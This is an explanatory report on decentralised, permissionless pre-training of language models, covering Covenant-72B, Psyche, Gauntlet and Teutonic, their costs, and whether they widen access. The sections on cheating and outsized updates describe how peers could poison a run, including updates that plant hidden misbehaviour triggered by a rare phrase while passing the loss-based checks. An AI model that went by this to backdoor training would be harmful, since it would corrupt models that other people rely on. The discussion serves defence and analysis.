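Learning@home, which Ryabinin and Gusev proposed in 2020, gives each volunteer some of the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The machines find one another through a directory they maintain jointly, and the model skips any expert that doesn't respond in time. Ryabinin and Gusev tested the idea on small models with simulated delays and failures. A year later, Diskin and colleagues presented DeDLOC, which gives each device a share of the computing and the averaging that suits its speed. About 40 volunteers used it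 to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model with 18 million parameters that did about as well on Bengali tests as much larger multilingual models.

INTELLECT-1, trained in 2024, was more than 500 times as big. Prime Intellect trained it with DiLoCo on up to 14 peers at a time, with 112 H100s between them. Lidin and colleagues report that the peers spent about 82% of their time computing. Like DeDLOC, INTELLECT-1 relied on whitelisted contributors.

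Nous Research released its Psyche network in May 2025, according to the company's list of releases. Psyche uses a version of the company's DeMo optimiser that sends only the sign of each selected wave component, which makes messages less than a third as large. Peers begin the next step while results from the last one are still arriving. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that a program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, keeps the list of participants and determines which text each trains on. Psyche's first model, Consilience, was meant to have 40 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

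The table compares the main pre-training runs. Each score is a model's average on seven standard tests, which Lidin and colleagues ran on three of the models. Compute is calculated as 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Peers | Who could join | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once | Approved participants | 57.7 |
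| Templar-1B (2025) | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | About 10²¹ | Best 15 in each round | Anyone | — |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | — | Approved participants | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 16.9 on average | Anyone | 69.6 |

Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite using nearly five times the compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, it scored 24.2, which is no better than guessing. The tested version had been trained on only 6% of the planned text, and a model stopped that early probably scores lower than it would if its schedule had been planned for that amount of text. For the first version, Nous Research had also decided not to use text chosen to raise test scores or a final phase of high-quality text. Even so, the result is poor for a model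 of that size.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model, which the company described in March 2026, took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The run ended slightly short of the goal of at least 1.2 trillion tokens that the same team had announced earlier in Templar Research's *checkpoint one*. The peers used SparseLoCo to compress their updates.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20 per round. Almost a third of the submitted work therefore went unused. Some of it may have been copied or worthless, but some came from honest peers that others outperformed.

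Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peers over the whole run, based on identification numbers on the blockchain. They call the total a lower bound because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also register several numbers, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent contributors.

Lidin and colleagues report that 94.5% of time was spent computing. This figure is the share of each round set aside for computing (20 minutes), so a fast peer that finished early would still count as busy.

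The total compute gives a better idea of how hard the chips worked. If each of the 6,190 rounds had 16.9 useful peers with eight B200s, each chip averaged

4.8 × 10²³ ÷ (16.9 × 8 × 6,190 × 1,200 seconds) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

during the computing periods, or about 21% of the B200's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Orion-100B managed 31% on older chips, despite having to pass activations over the internet. Covenant-72B's peers may have lost time because the window had to suit the slower ones. At 21 minutes per round, the run would have lasted about three months.

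Towards the end of training, the loss stopped falling, so the team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. For the last 14 billion tokens, they switched from ordinary web text to a mixture with more instructions, code and mathematics.

### Baselines from 2023 and 2024

Lidin and colleagues compare the model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the open-source project LLM360 released in 2024. Both were trained on conventional clusters. All the scores in the table are percentages from the team's own tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

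| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
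| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 with slightly less compute, and a little worse than LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. That is a good result for a model trained on machines contributed by independent owners. But its lead on MMLU depends on the last 1.3% of the training text, for which the run switched to a better data mixture. Before the switch, it scored 62.5, below both other models.

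The baselines also make the model look more modern than it is. Developers have learned a lot about filtering web text since Meta trained Llama 2, and Covenant-72B was trained on a newer collection. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences to data and training recipes rather than infrastructure. Matching a 2023 model with newer data therefore doesn't show that decentralised training preserves quality. To show that, the team would have had to train the same model on the same text in one cluster, which would have been very expensive. They report making that comparison only in small experiments.

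Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Before further training, the model can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time.

Covenant AI extended this to 8,192 tokens when it turned the model into a chatbot. It did that training itself, without the network of peers. The chatbot follows instructions better than K2's (64.7 against 45.5 on the IFEval test), but does worse at school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0) and difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8).

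### Three ways to cheat

Contributors to an open run have no contract, and if they are paid, some will try to earn the money with as little work as possible. A peer can upload noise instead of training. It can copy another peer's update, or register several times and send the same update under each name. It can also send an update that damages the model, deliberately or by mistake.

Checking work by repeating it is much harder for training than for the generated text in INTELLECT-2. Two identical chips may round the same calculation differently, and these differences build up over billions of operations. In Psyche, each peer's copy of the model also differs very slightly from the others, and this affects which parts of the update the peer sends.

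Nous Research therefore wants to have two peers do the same work and accept the results if they are similar enough. It suggests measuring similarity in several ways at once, because an attacker can fool any single measure. For example, counting the entries that two updates have in common wouldn't reveal that someone had rearranged them. Too strict a similarity threshold would reject honest peers, while too loose a threshold would let an attacker gradually steer the model. When it launched Psyche, the company called practical verification "still an open problem".

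### Scoring an update by what it does to the loss

Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, measures whether a peer's update helps, regardless of how the peer produced it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, along with Templar-1B, which they believe was the first language model pre-training run that anyone could join.

A validator, a program that holds its own copy of the model, tests the update on a small sample of text D:

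score(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the current parameters, Δ for the peer's update, L for the loss, and β for a small step size. If the loss on the sample is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after it, the score is 0.003. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. The validator takes a smaller step than training does, because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many, and large steps made the ranking of peers inconsistent.

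Raw scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a peer that does the same thing every time. The validator also can't test every peer, and in Templar-1B it tested five per round. It therefore only ranks the tested peers against each other and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating rises if it keeps finishing ahead of highly rated peers.

Lidin and colleagues tested the rating in a simulation with three peers. One processed twice as much text as normal and soon had a clearly higher rating. Another paused for three rounds, then continued from an outdated model, and its rating soon fell behind. The simulation was very small and did not test attempts to deceive the validator.

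### Catching copied work

A copied update would pass this test, since it lowers the loss as much as the original. To detect copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text in every round. The validator then compares how much the update lowers the loss on the peer's assigned text and on text chosen at random. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest peer's update should lower the loss more on the assigned text. A copied update was trained on someone else's text, so it should do no better on the copier's assigned text than on the random text.

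One comparison can easily go wrong by chance, so the validator keeps a running average μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text wins, −1 if the random text wins)

where γ determines how slowly old results fade. If an honest peer wins 80% of the comparisons, its average settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier wins about half and ends up near 0. The validator multiplies μ by the peer's rating to get its overall score, so a copier with an excellent rating still earns almost nothing.

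The assigned sets could overlap in Covenant-72B, which makes the test slightly less precise. Peers may also use extra text of their own. This is deliberate, because Lidin and colleagues want peers to compete by improving their hardware or methods, and a check that recalculated a prescribed piece of work would put peers who did so at a disadvantage.

Templar-1B's loss fell faster at first than that of a conventional run with the same number of peers, perhaps because some peers did more than the standard script required. Both models ended with a score of 51.0 on HellaSwag, and on ARC-Easy Templar-1B scored 59.2 and the conventional model 58.9. The conventional model was trained on 120 billion tokens and Templar-1B on an estimated 100 to 200 billion, so these scores are weak evidence about efficiency.

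### Cheap checks for everyone

The tests above require running the model, so the validator applies faster checks to many more peers. It looks for updates that are missing, badly formatted, or uploaded outside the short period allowed, using the blockchain as a common clock.

Peers also send two numbers from each of their parameter tables, and the validator compares them with its own values. In Templar-1B, every round moved each parameter up or down by a fixed amount, the learning rate α. Dividing the average difference by α therefore gives a rough count of how many rounds a peer is out of step. If a peer's values differ from the validator's by 0.0008 on average and α is 0.0002, the peer is about four rounds out of step, which is over the limit of three.

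Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so a peer that fails five in a row keeps 24% of its score and will probably lose its place among the peers whose updates count.

### Limiting outsized updates

A single very large update could ruin a model before anyone lowered the sender's score. Suppose 20 peers take part and one sends an update 100 times as large as each of the others. In a plain average, that update would count about five times as much as the other 19 combined.

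Templar-1B rescaled every update to the same length before combining them, then used only the sign of each entry in the result. Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to the median length in the round. The median hardly moves when a few peers send extreme values, so the oversized update would count for roughly a twentieth of the total. Lidin and colleagues report that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty peers in the live Templar-1B run and did no harm in simulations where every peer cooperated.

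Rescaling limits how far a bad update can move the model, but the update can still point in a harmful direction. Many updates are also used without a loss test. In Templar-1B, each round used 15 updates and the validator tested five peers, so at least ten of the 15 were chosen based on earlier results. A peer could behave well until it earned a high rating and then attack.

Subtle manipulation is harder to rule out. The validator measures average prediction error on ordinary text, so an update that improves the model in general while teaching it to misbehave in response to a rare phrase could still score well. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and they chose not to use several more sophisticated defences because these slow training down.

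### What has gone wrong so far

Little has been published about attacks. Lidin and colleagues mention faulty peers in Templar-1B and suspected copying in Covenant-72B, but they don't count the cases or describe any in detail. They also warn that honest peers can send damaging updates while trying to raise their income, for example by using settings that improve their score in the current round but harm later rounds.

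An earlier version of the system let the peers' models drift apart from the validator's. When an update scored badly, the team couldn't tell whether the peer had done poor work or had a different model. The team now requires all participants to stay synchronised, although methods that tolerate drift cope better with uneven connections.

Covenant-72B's scores show that any attacks that took place did not ruin the model, but they don't rule out that someone planted hidden behaviour in it. Almost all the evidence also comes from the people who built the system, who had good reason to want the run to look robust.

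### Payment in tokens

Contributors to Covenant-72B supplied machines that cost about $1,200 a day, by Cruz's estimate. As an incentive, Gauntlet pays contributors in cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain made up of many separate projects called subnets.

According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the network creates new units of its token, TAO, with every block it adds to the chain, and divides them among subnets based on how much TAO people have staked on each (committed in support of it). Within the training subnet, validators' scores determine each peer's share. Peers get paid even if nobody buys or uses the finished model, but the value of their pay depends on the tokens' market price, so they earn less for the same work when the price falls.

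Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the group from each peer's score and squares the difference before dividing the reward. Suppose an owner has ten GPUs and the difference is proportional to computing power. Ten separate peers with a difference of 1 each would earn 10 × 1² = 10 shares, while one peer combining all ten GPUs would have a difference of 10 and earn 10² = 100. The rule discourages people from registering many weak peers, but it also means a contributor with modest equipment earns far less per GPU than one with a large server.

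Validators must stake their own tokens, which they can lose if they cheat, and the network combines several validators' scores. In Templar-1B, however, only the validator with the largest stake chose which updates to use and supplied the official copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could spread these tasks over several validators.

The blockchain that supports the training run is less open than the run itself. According to Blockworks, one organisation, the Rao Foundation, operates the machines that add blocks to the chain, and a group called the Triumvirate holds the keys needed to change its software. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves has published a plan to decentralise the chain fully by about December 2027.

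### When peers leave

SparseLoCo can combine any number of updates, so a missing peer doesn't stop the others. Covenant-72B was also designed to keep more peers active than it could use. When a chosen peer dropped out, the next best took its place, and the chance of a reward encouraged others to join. Participation still varied and averaged 16.9 peers, so the run often fell short of its limit of 20.

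Newcomers join by opening an online storage account and publishing its address on the blockchain, along with a key for reading it. The other peers can then download the newcomers' updates without having been introduced to them. The storage is with the cloud company Cloudflare, so people do not have to connect home or office machines directly, but if the service fails, the whole run stops.

Psyche's machines usually connect directly to each other. Its runs are divided into epochs of several hundred steps, and peers can join or leave between epochs without disrupting the others. New peers download the model from a public website or collect its layers from several existing peers. Nous Research hopes that owners of idle GPUs will lend them more cheaply if they can take them back at short notice.

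When a peer disconnects in the middle of an epoch, other peers report that its results haven't arrived. After enough reports, the coordinator removes it and gives its training text to another peer. In each step, a few randomly chosen peers act as witnesses and confirm which results they received. If too few peers remain, the run saves the model and pauses until more join.

All of this protects a run against the loss of individual contributors. The organisation behind it can still leave, and Covenant AI did.

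### After Covenant-72B

Soon after publishing its results, Covenant AI withdrew from Bittensor. Its founder, Samuel Dare, accused Steeves of cutting off token payments to the company's subnets and shutting down their infrastructure, according to *'It is decentralization theatre'*, a report by the cryptocurrency news site The Block. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and other Bittensor users criticised Covenant AI for leaving without warning. The price of TAO fell 15%. Dare promised new projects elsewhere, but the company doesn't seem to have announced another large run since.

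The dispute did not damage Covenant-72B because training was already complete. If it had happened halfway through, the peers would have lost their income and presumably most would have left, which Gauntlet cannot prevent.

Steeves, who had co-written the Gauntlet paper, replaced the company's system with one called Teutonic. Contributors, whom Bittensor calls miners, no longer pool their updates. Each takes the current best model and trains it alone, using any data and equipment. If the result is better, it becomes the new "king" and the starting point for everyone else. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* (2026), an article on a Bittensor fan site, explains that the king's owner collects the subnet's entire reward.

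dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the project's description of its first finished model, reports 2,163 contests over 70 days in the summer of 2026. The system compared the two models on identical text and required an improvement that chance would produce less than once in a thousand contests. Challengers won 203 times, or 9%.

This removes most of the difficulties of an open run. A miner only has to upload a finished model occasionally, about 17 gigabytes for one with 8.6 billion parameters, and the project can ignore how the miner trained it. But the method doesn't combine the miners' computing power. Winning work builds on earlier winning work, while the losers' work in the other 91% of contests is wasted. Each miner also needs enough memory to train the whole model.

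According to its developers, the model averages 62.3 on 11 tests, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B, which is eight times as large. In the same document, they say that nobody has reproduced the scores, and they don't name the 12 datasets used in the contests or say whether anyone checked them for the test questions. Miners could also train on any data they liked. The best model was the 191st king, not the last, so the final winners improved on the text used in the contests without becoming better overall.

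Psyche has moved to smaller goals as well. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as a successful proof that the network works and announces several new models to be trained in parallel. Lidin and colleagues still called the Consilience run ongoing in March 2026, but there is no sign that it came near 20 trillion tokens. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* has since presented the company's first production model to get all of its post-training, the stage after pre-training, on Psyche. The machines were in datacentres connected over the open internet.

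Bittensor also remains active, and some of its projects use much cheaper equipment. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release about a conference in September, mentions an 8-billion-parameter training run that cost $6,500 on RTX 5090 gaming cards. It gives no test scores or amount of training text, so the price can't be compared with that of other runs.

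No community run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have finished. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Macrocosmos rented all the machines and used less than a six-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. TAO Daily quotes Steeves, under his online name Const, as promising a model with a trillion parameters. The next step towards it is Teutonic-II, a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion. In August 2026, a copy that greyAll had posted online as *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* still contained only random starting values. At 10 bytes per parameter, one server with eight B200s has barely enough memory for a miner to train a model of that size. For a trillion parameters, each challenger would need seven such servers.

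## Whether decentralised training widens access to large models

Supporters of community-driven training hope it will let people without a datacentre build large models. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) supports this goal on scientific grounds, because outsiders can't review or replicate the work when a few companies develop the most capable models behind closed doors. Kryś and colleagues add the political argument that cheap models owned jointly by their contributors might protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. Jack Clark calls decentralised training a "political technology" because it lets actors outside the big companies take part, according to *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, an article on the German cryptocurrency site BTC-ECHO.

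Jake Brukhman's opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026) makes the boldest case that decentralised training widens access. He writes that critics called it impossible, then too expensive, then fit only for small models, and that a new training run proved them wrong each time. He argues that a network can use devices people have already paid for, in places where power is cheap. He also thinks such a network could fund open models, which are very expensive to build but cost almost nothing to copy. If contributors earned a return in tradable tokens, open models would no longer depend on companies willing to absorb the losses.

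Brukhman founded CoinFund, a cryptocurrency investment firm that has backed Pluralis and Prime Intellect, so he gains if readers agree. He also writes that Pluralis's second run used thousands of GPUs, but Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributed machines.

For decentralised training to widen access to large models, the world must have enough idle compute, and someone must be able to gather it. Training on it can't be so inefficient that it cancels the benefit of the extra compute. Ordinary people must also be able to take part and gain some control over the model they help to make.

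### How much compute is idle

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. One of the largest datacentres, Anthropic's in New Carlisle, had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that a decentralised network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute for the same result, so it would have to gather 11% of the world's stock to match that site.

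The stock of AI chips has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s.

These figures are for existing chips, most of which are in use. Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction could be idle for long periods but doesn't estimate how large it is. Owners of idle datacentre chips can also rent them out, and rents for H200s more than doubled in 2026. A training project therefore has to outbid other customers for much of this compute.

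### How long catching up would take

Epoch AI also found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold a year for frontier training. The largest decentralised runs had still used only roughly a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, which was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At these rates the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. A gap of G therefore closes after

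t = ln G ÷ ln 4 years

A 1,000-fold gap in compute would close in 5.0 years, at the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a roughly 2,000-fold gap. It may have based this estimate on Consilience, which used about 1,700 times less compute than Grok 4.

Doubling the starting gap adds only half a year to the time needed to catch up. The growth rate matters far more, and it is uncertain. For example, 600,000-fold growth spread over five full years is 14-fold a year rather than 20-fold. The table shows the years needed to catch up if the frontier keeps growing 5-fold a year.

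| Starting gap | Growth of 20-fold a year | 14-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 13.3 |

Newer runs suggest slower growth than any of these columns. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had finished 16 months earlier. That is growth of just under 5-fold a year, about the same as at the frontier. No larger community run seems to have finished since, so growth over the two years to late 2026 was closer to 3-fold a year. At that rate, the gap with the frontier would widen. Records set by single runs are erratic, though, and one run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 times as much as Covenant-72B, could restore the trend.

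Frontier compute is also harder to measure than it was. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, with about 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the ratio was already about 3,000 when Covenant-72B appeared.

Brukhman uses the same Epoch AI figures to argue that decentralised training is closing the gap four times as fast as datacentres are scaling. He concludes that the gap will close and only the timing is uncertain, but the training runs since then don't support that confidence.

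### Folding@home and Bitcoin as precedents

To judge how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other networks have gathered. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days, a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 but only 4% of the amount used for Grok 4.

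The estimate is pessimistic in assuming the hardware of 2020. Kryś and colleagues attribute about 94% of Folding@home's computing to 280,000 GPUs, or 8 trillion FLOP per second each. In the stages of Pluralis's second run that were open to outsiders, the average machine achieved about 70 trillion FLOP per second while training. At that rate, 280,000 machines could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a third of Grok 4's total. But the machines in Pluralis's run were much better than what most volunteers own, and Folding@home's volunteers didn't need fast connections to one another.

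Bitcoin is the more favourable precedent for decentralised training. Its network performs about 943 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, and a mining company estimates that each exahash per second of capacity costs $30 million to build. At that rate, the whole network would cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The same money would build a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

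Bitcoin's machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much investment a token can attract. That investment may not widen access, because rewards big enough to attract $30 billion will also attract professional operators, who can undercut people running machines at home. IREN, the company behind the cost figure, already runs large industrial sites.

AI networks have attracted far less money. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the leading startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, half a percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. BTC-ECHO puts the combined market value of Bittensor's subnets at just over $1 billion. It also reports that Bittensor halved its daily output of new tokens in December 2025, from 7,200 to 3,600, so the rewards contributors share are now worth less unless the token's price rises.

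From the two precedents, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It expects this to allow three to six more years of growth at the current rate, which is 20-fold a year. At that rate, however, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The estimate of three to six years comes from using 4-fold annual growth, the rate at which the gap with the frontier closes. Using that rate makes sense only if the ceilings on decentralised compute rise 5-fold a year. If they stay fixed, growth stops by late 2028, with the frontier still about 20 times ahead.

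Epoch AI's figure for the speed of Covenant AI's network also makes the network look larger than it was. The figure is 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier datacentre. But training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes, an average of only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The higher figure may be the chips' theoretical speed. At the speed the run achieved, the network was about 1/5,000 as fast as the datacentre.

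Both corrections strengthen Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised runs won't reach the frontier this decade. The growth trend alone supported that conclusion only narrowly, because it would have closed a 1,000-fold gap at the end of 2030.

### More volunteers than places

Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses from which people tried to join Pluralis's second run, which had room for only 60 contributed machines at a time. People at 208 of those addresses got in at least once during the run, typically after 5.8 hours of repeated requests. Most of the rest gave up within minutes.

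Pluralis couldn't accept everyone, because more machines per stage would have meant more copies drifting apart. The company therefore added none to the last stage, even though that stage was slowing down all the others. Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates per round, and Cruz argues that adding full replicas brings diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen.

The largest open runs have therefore used tens of peers at a time, while Folding@home used hundreds of thousands of machines. A project can grow by requiring bigger peers, but that shuts out people with ordinary computers. It can also split the model into more stages, although in Pluralis's system every batch then makes more trips over the internet.

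### What the lost efficiency costs

Some evidence suggests that small decentralised runs lose little quality. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index of model capabilities, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from about the same time with similar training compute. This is only one comparison, and the Qwen model is small and built for programming.

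Epoch AI also estimated how much known methods could scale up a run like INTELLECT-1. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 8, and only a quarter of the values, would allow a model eight times as large. Since the training text grows with the model, compute would rise 64-fold. Sending updates while training continues could double the model's size again, quadrupling the compute. Together, these changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 3% of Grok 4's total. Covenant-72B sent less than 2% of its values, so further compression may be possible, but nobody has tested such compression on much larger runs.

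The loss matters mainly as a cost to anyone who has to pay for machines. Cruz calls Orion-100B an economically compelling case for distributed training because its scattered A100s cost only $1.25 an hour each. The table compares the speed those A100s achieved, including pauses for synchronisation, with the speed of newer chips in one place, assuming the newer chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed. The H200 price is AWS's July rate for a reserved block, and the H100 price is the mid-October market rate that EconoTimes reported.

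| Chips | Price per hour | Speed achieved, FLOP per second | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s in Orion-100B | $1.25 | 79 trillion | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200s in an AWS block | $5.97 | 396 trillion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100s at the market rate | $2.74 | 396 trillion | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The scattered chips were no cheaper per unit of training than AWS's reserved block, and they cost more than twice as much as H100s at the market rate. That rate may include machines without the fast links a cluster needs, so the true difference could be smaller. Cruz's case would be much stronger with the discounted interruptible machines he plans to use later.

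Volunteers change the calculation, because the project pays for neither their machines nor their electricity.

### The price of taking part

The cost of taking part varies enormously from run to run.

| Run | Minimum for one peer | Approximate cost | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Eight B200s | $50 an hour in mid-2026, $76 by late November | Anyone |
| Teutonic-I | About 86 GB of GPU memory, such as two H100s | $5.50 an hour | Anyone, but only winners earn |
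| Orion-100B | One A100 | $1.25 an hour | No outsiders |
| Pluralis's second run | One approved GPU with 24 GB, 80 GB of RAM and a 200 Mb/s connection | Electricity, for someone who owns the machine | Anyone, up to 60 at a time |

Splitting the model lowers the price of entry without making training cheaper. Cruz claims an entry cost 2.5 times lower than Covenant-72B's, based on the hourly price of a whole replica, which is $20 for his sixteen A100s and $50 for Covenant-72B's eight B200s. For a single participant the difference is 40-fold, because one A100 costs $1.25 an hour. But the eight B200s have about 3.6 times the theoretical speed of the sixteen A100s, so they provide more computing per dollar.

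Pluralis came closest to a run for ordinary people, but the contributed machines shifted over time towards newer and professional cards. The company admitted only consumer and workstation GPUs, plus the L40S, a datacentre card. According to Avraham and colleagues, the RTX 4090 gaming card fell from about 32% of the contributed machines in late May to 9% in late June, while the newer RTX 5090 rose from 17% to 31%. By then, two professional cards, the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000, made up 58%.

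The connection requirement also excluded many homes. Pluralis calculated that a contributor needs 113 to 186 Mb/s in the worst case. In its tests, machines at 50 or 100 Mb/s more often failed to complete their exchanges, so it set the minimum at 200 Mb/s, with a maximum delay of 80 milliseconds. These limits had good technical reasons, but in practice they narrowed "anyone" to hobbyists with expensive equipment and people who rent or run servers.

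### Joining a run or downloading a model

People who only want to use a strong model don't need to train one, because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. For cyber skills, Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. Covenant-72B performs about as well as open models from 2023 and 2024, so the best open-weight models are far better than it is.

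People can also adapt downloaded models, which weakens one of Brukhman's arguments. He expects open communities to succeed with specialised models for fields such as biology, which need less compute than a frontier model. As evidence, he mentions that an Apple laptop can now fine-tune serious models without a datacentre or permission, but a biologist who fine-tunes a model on a laptop doesn't need a network of peers either.

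Joining a run makes more sense as insurance in case companies stop releasing open weights, which is when Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most. Brukhman sees signs of this, since Alibaba has released three closed models in a row. But the short lag suggests that companies were still releasing open-weight models in 2026. If they stopped, the models already released would remain available, and a community could continue training those instead of starting from scratch. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, starting from another developer's model.

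A group that trains from scratch can also choose the training text and know exactly what went into the model. But so far the organisers, not the contributors, have made most of the decisions. Pluralis picked the training text and the model's design, and assigned each machine to a stage. Teutonic's miners have more freedom because they choose their own data. In most other runs, a contributor had less say over the result than someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

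### Who controls the finished weights

Prime Intellect and Covenant AI published the weights of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Publishing the weights widens access the most, because people who couldn't afford to take part in training can still use and modify the models. However, it gives contributors no special control over the models and nothing to sell.

*DeRelayL* (2026) proposes a "semi-open-source" approach in which participants take turns training a model, and those who contribute enough receive the weights. But any recipient could post the weights online, and then everyone else could get the model without contributing.

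Pluralis wants to prevent copying by ensuring that no participant ever holds the whole model. Even if the layers are split into stages held by different participants, a patient participant could collect one stage after another. *Unextractable Protocol Models* therefore has the network keep changing the stages in ways that cancel out. In a simple case, one stage could double its output while the next halves its input. The whole model behaves as before, but an old copy of the first stage no longer works with a new copy of the second. In one test, making a usable model out of mismatched pieces took at least 80% of the compute needed for ordinary training.

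The network could then charge for using the model and pay its contributors, but the better it protected their income, the less it would widen access for everyone else. For outsiders, the model would be much like a closed one with many owners, since they couldn't download it, inspect it or adapt it on their own machines.

Pluralis has not yet given up its own access to a model. In the second run, its machines regularly saved every stage of the model to cloud storage, and the company could have assembled the full model from those files. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but the team acknowledges that the run wasn't decentralised in this sense and depended on Pluralis's machines.

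Tokens could record who owns a share, but people can buy them as well as earn them, so an investor who never contributed a GPU could end up with more control than the people who did the training. Investors already influence which projects get paid. On Bittensor, according to BTC-ECHO, a subnet receives new tokens only if more money flows into it than out. A training run's budget there therefore depends on what speculators expect. Such an arrangement can collapse quickly, as Covenant AI's dispute with the network's co-founder showed.

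### If large companies use the same methods

Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can quickly adopt any method that works. Google has already done so with Decoupled DiLoCo. The largest companies also have advantages that better communication doesn't remove. They can more easily afford fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

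The methods help outsiders more than they help companies with their own fibre. Such a company can already exchange data quickly, so it mainly gains protection against failing chips. For people on home connections, sending thousands of times less data can make training possible. However, outsiders start with only about a thousandth of the compute.

How much this objection matters depends on why people want access. A university group that wants to study how a 70-billion-parameter model learns loses nothing when Google trains a bigger one. But the objection is serious for people who want a counterweight to the large companies, because they need models that can compete with those companies' models.

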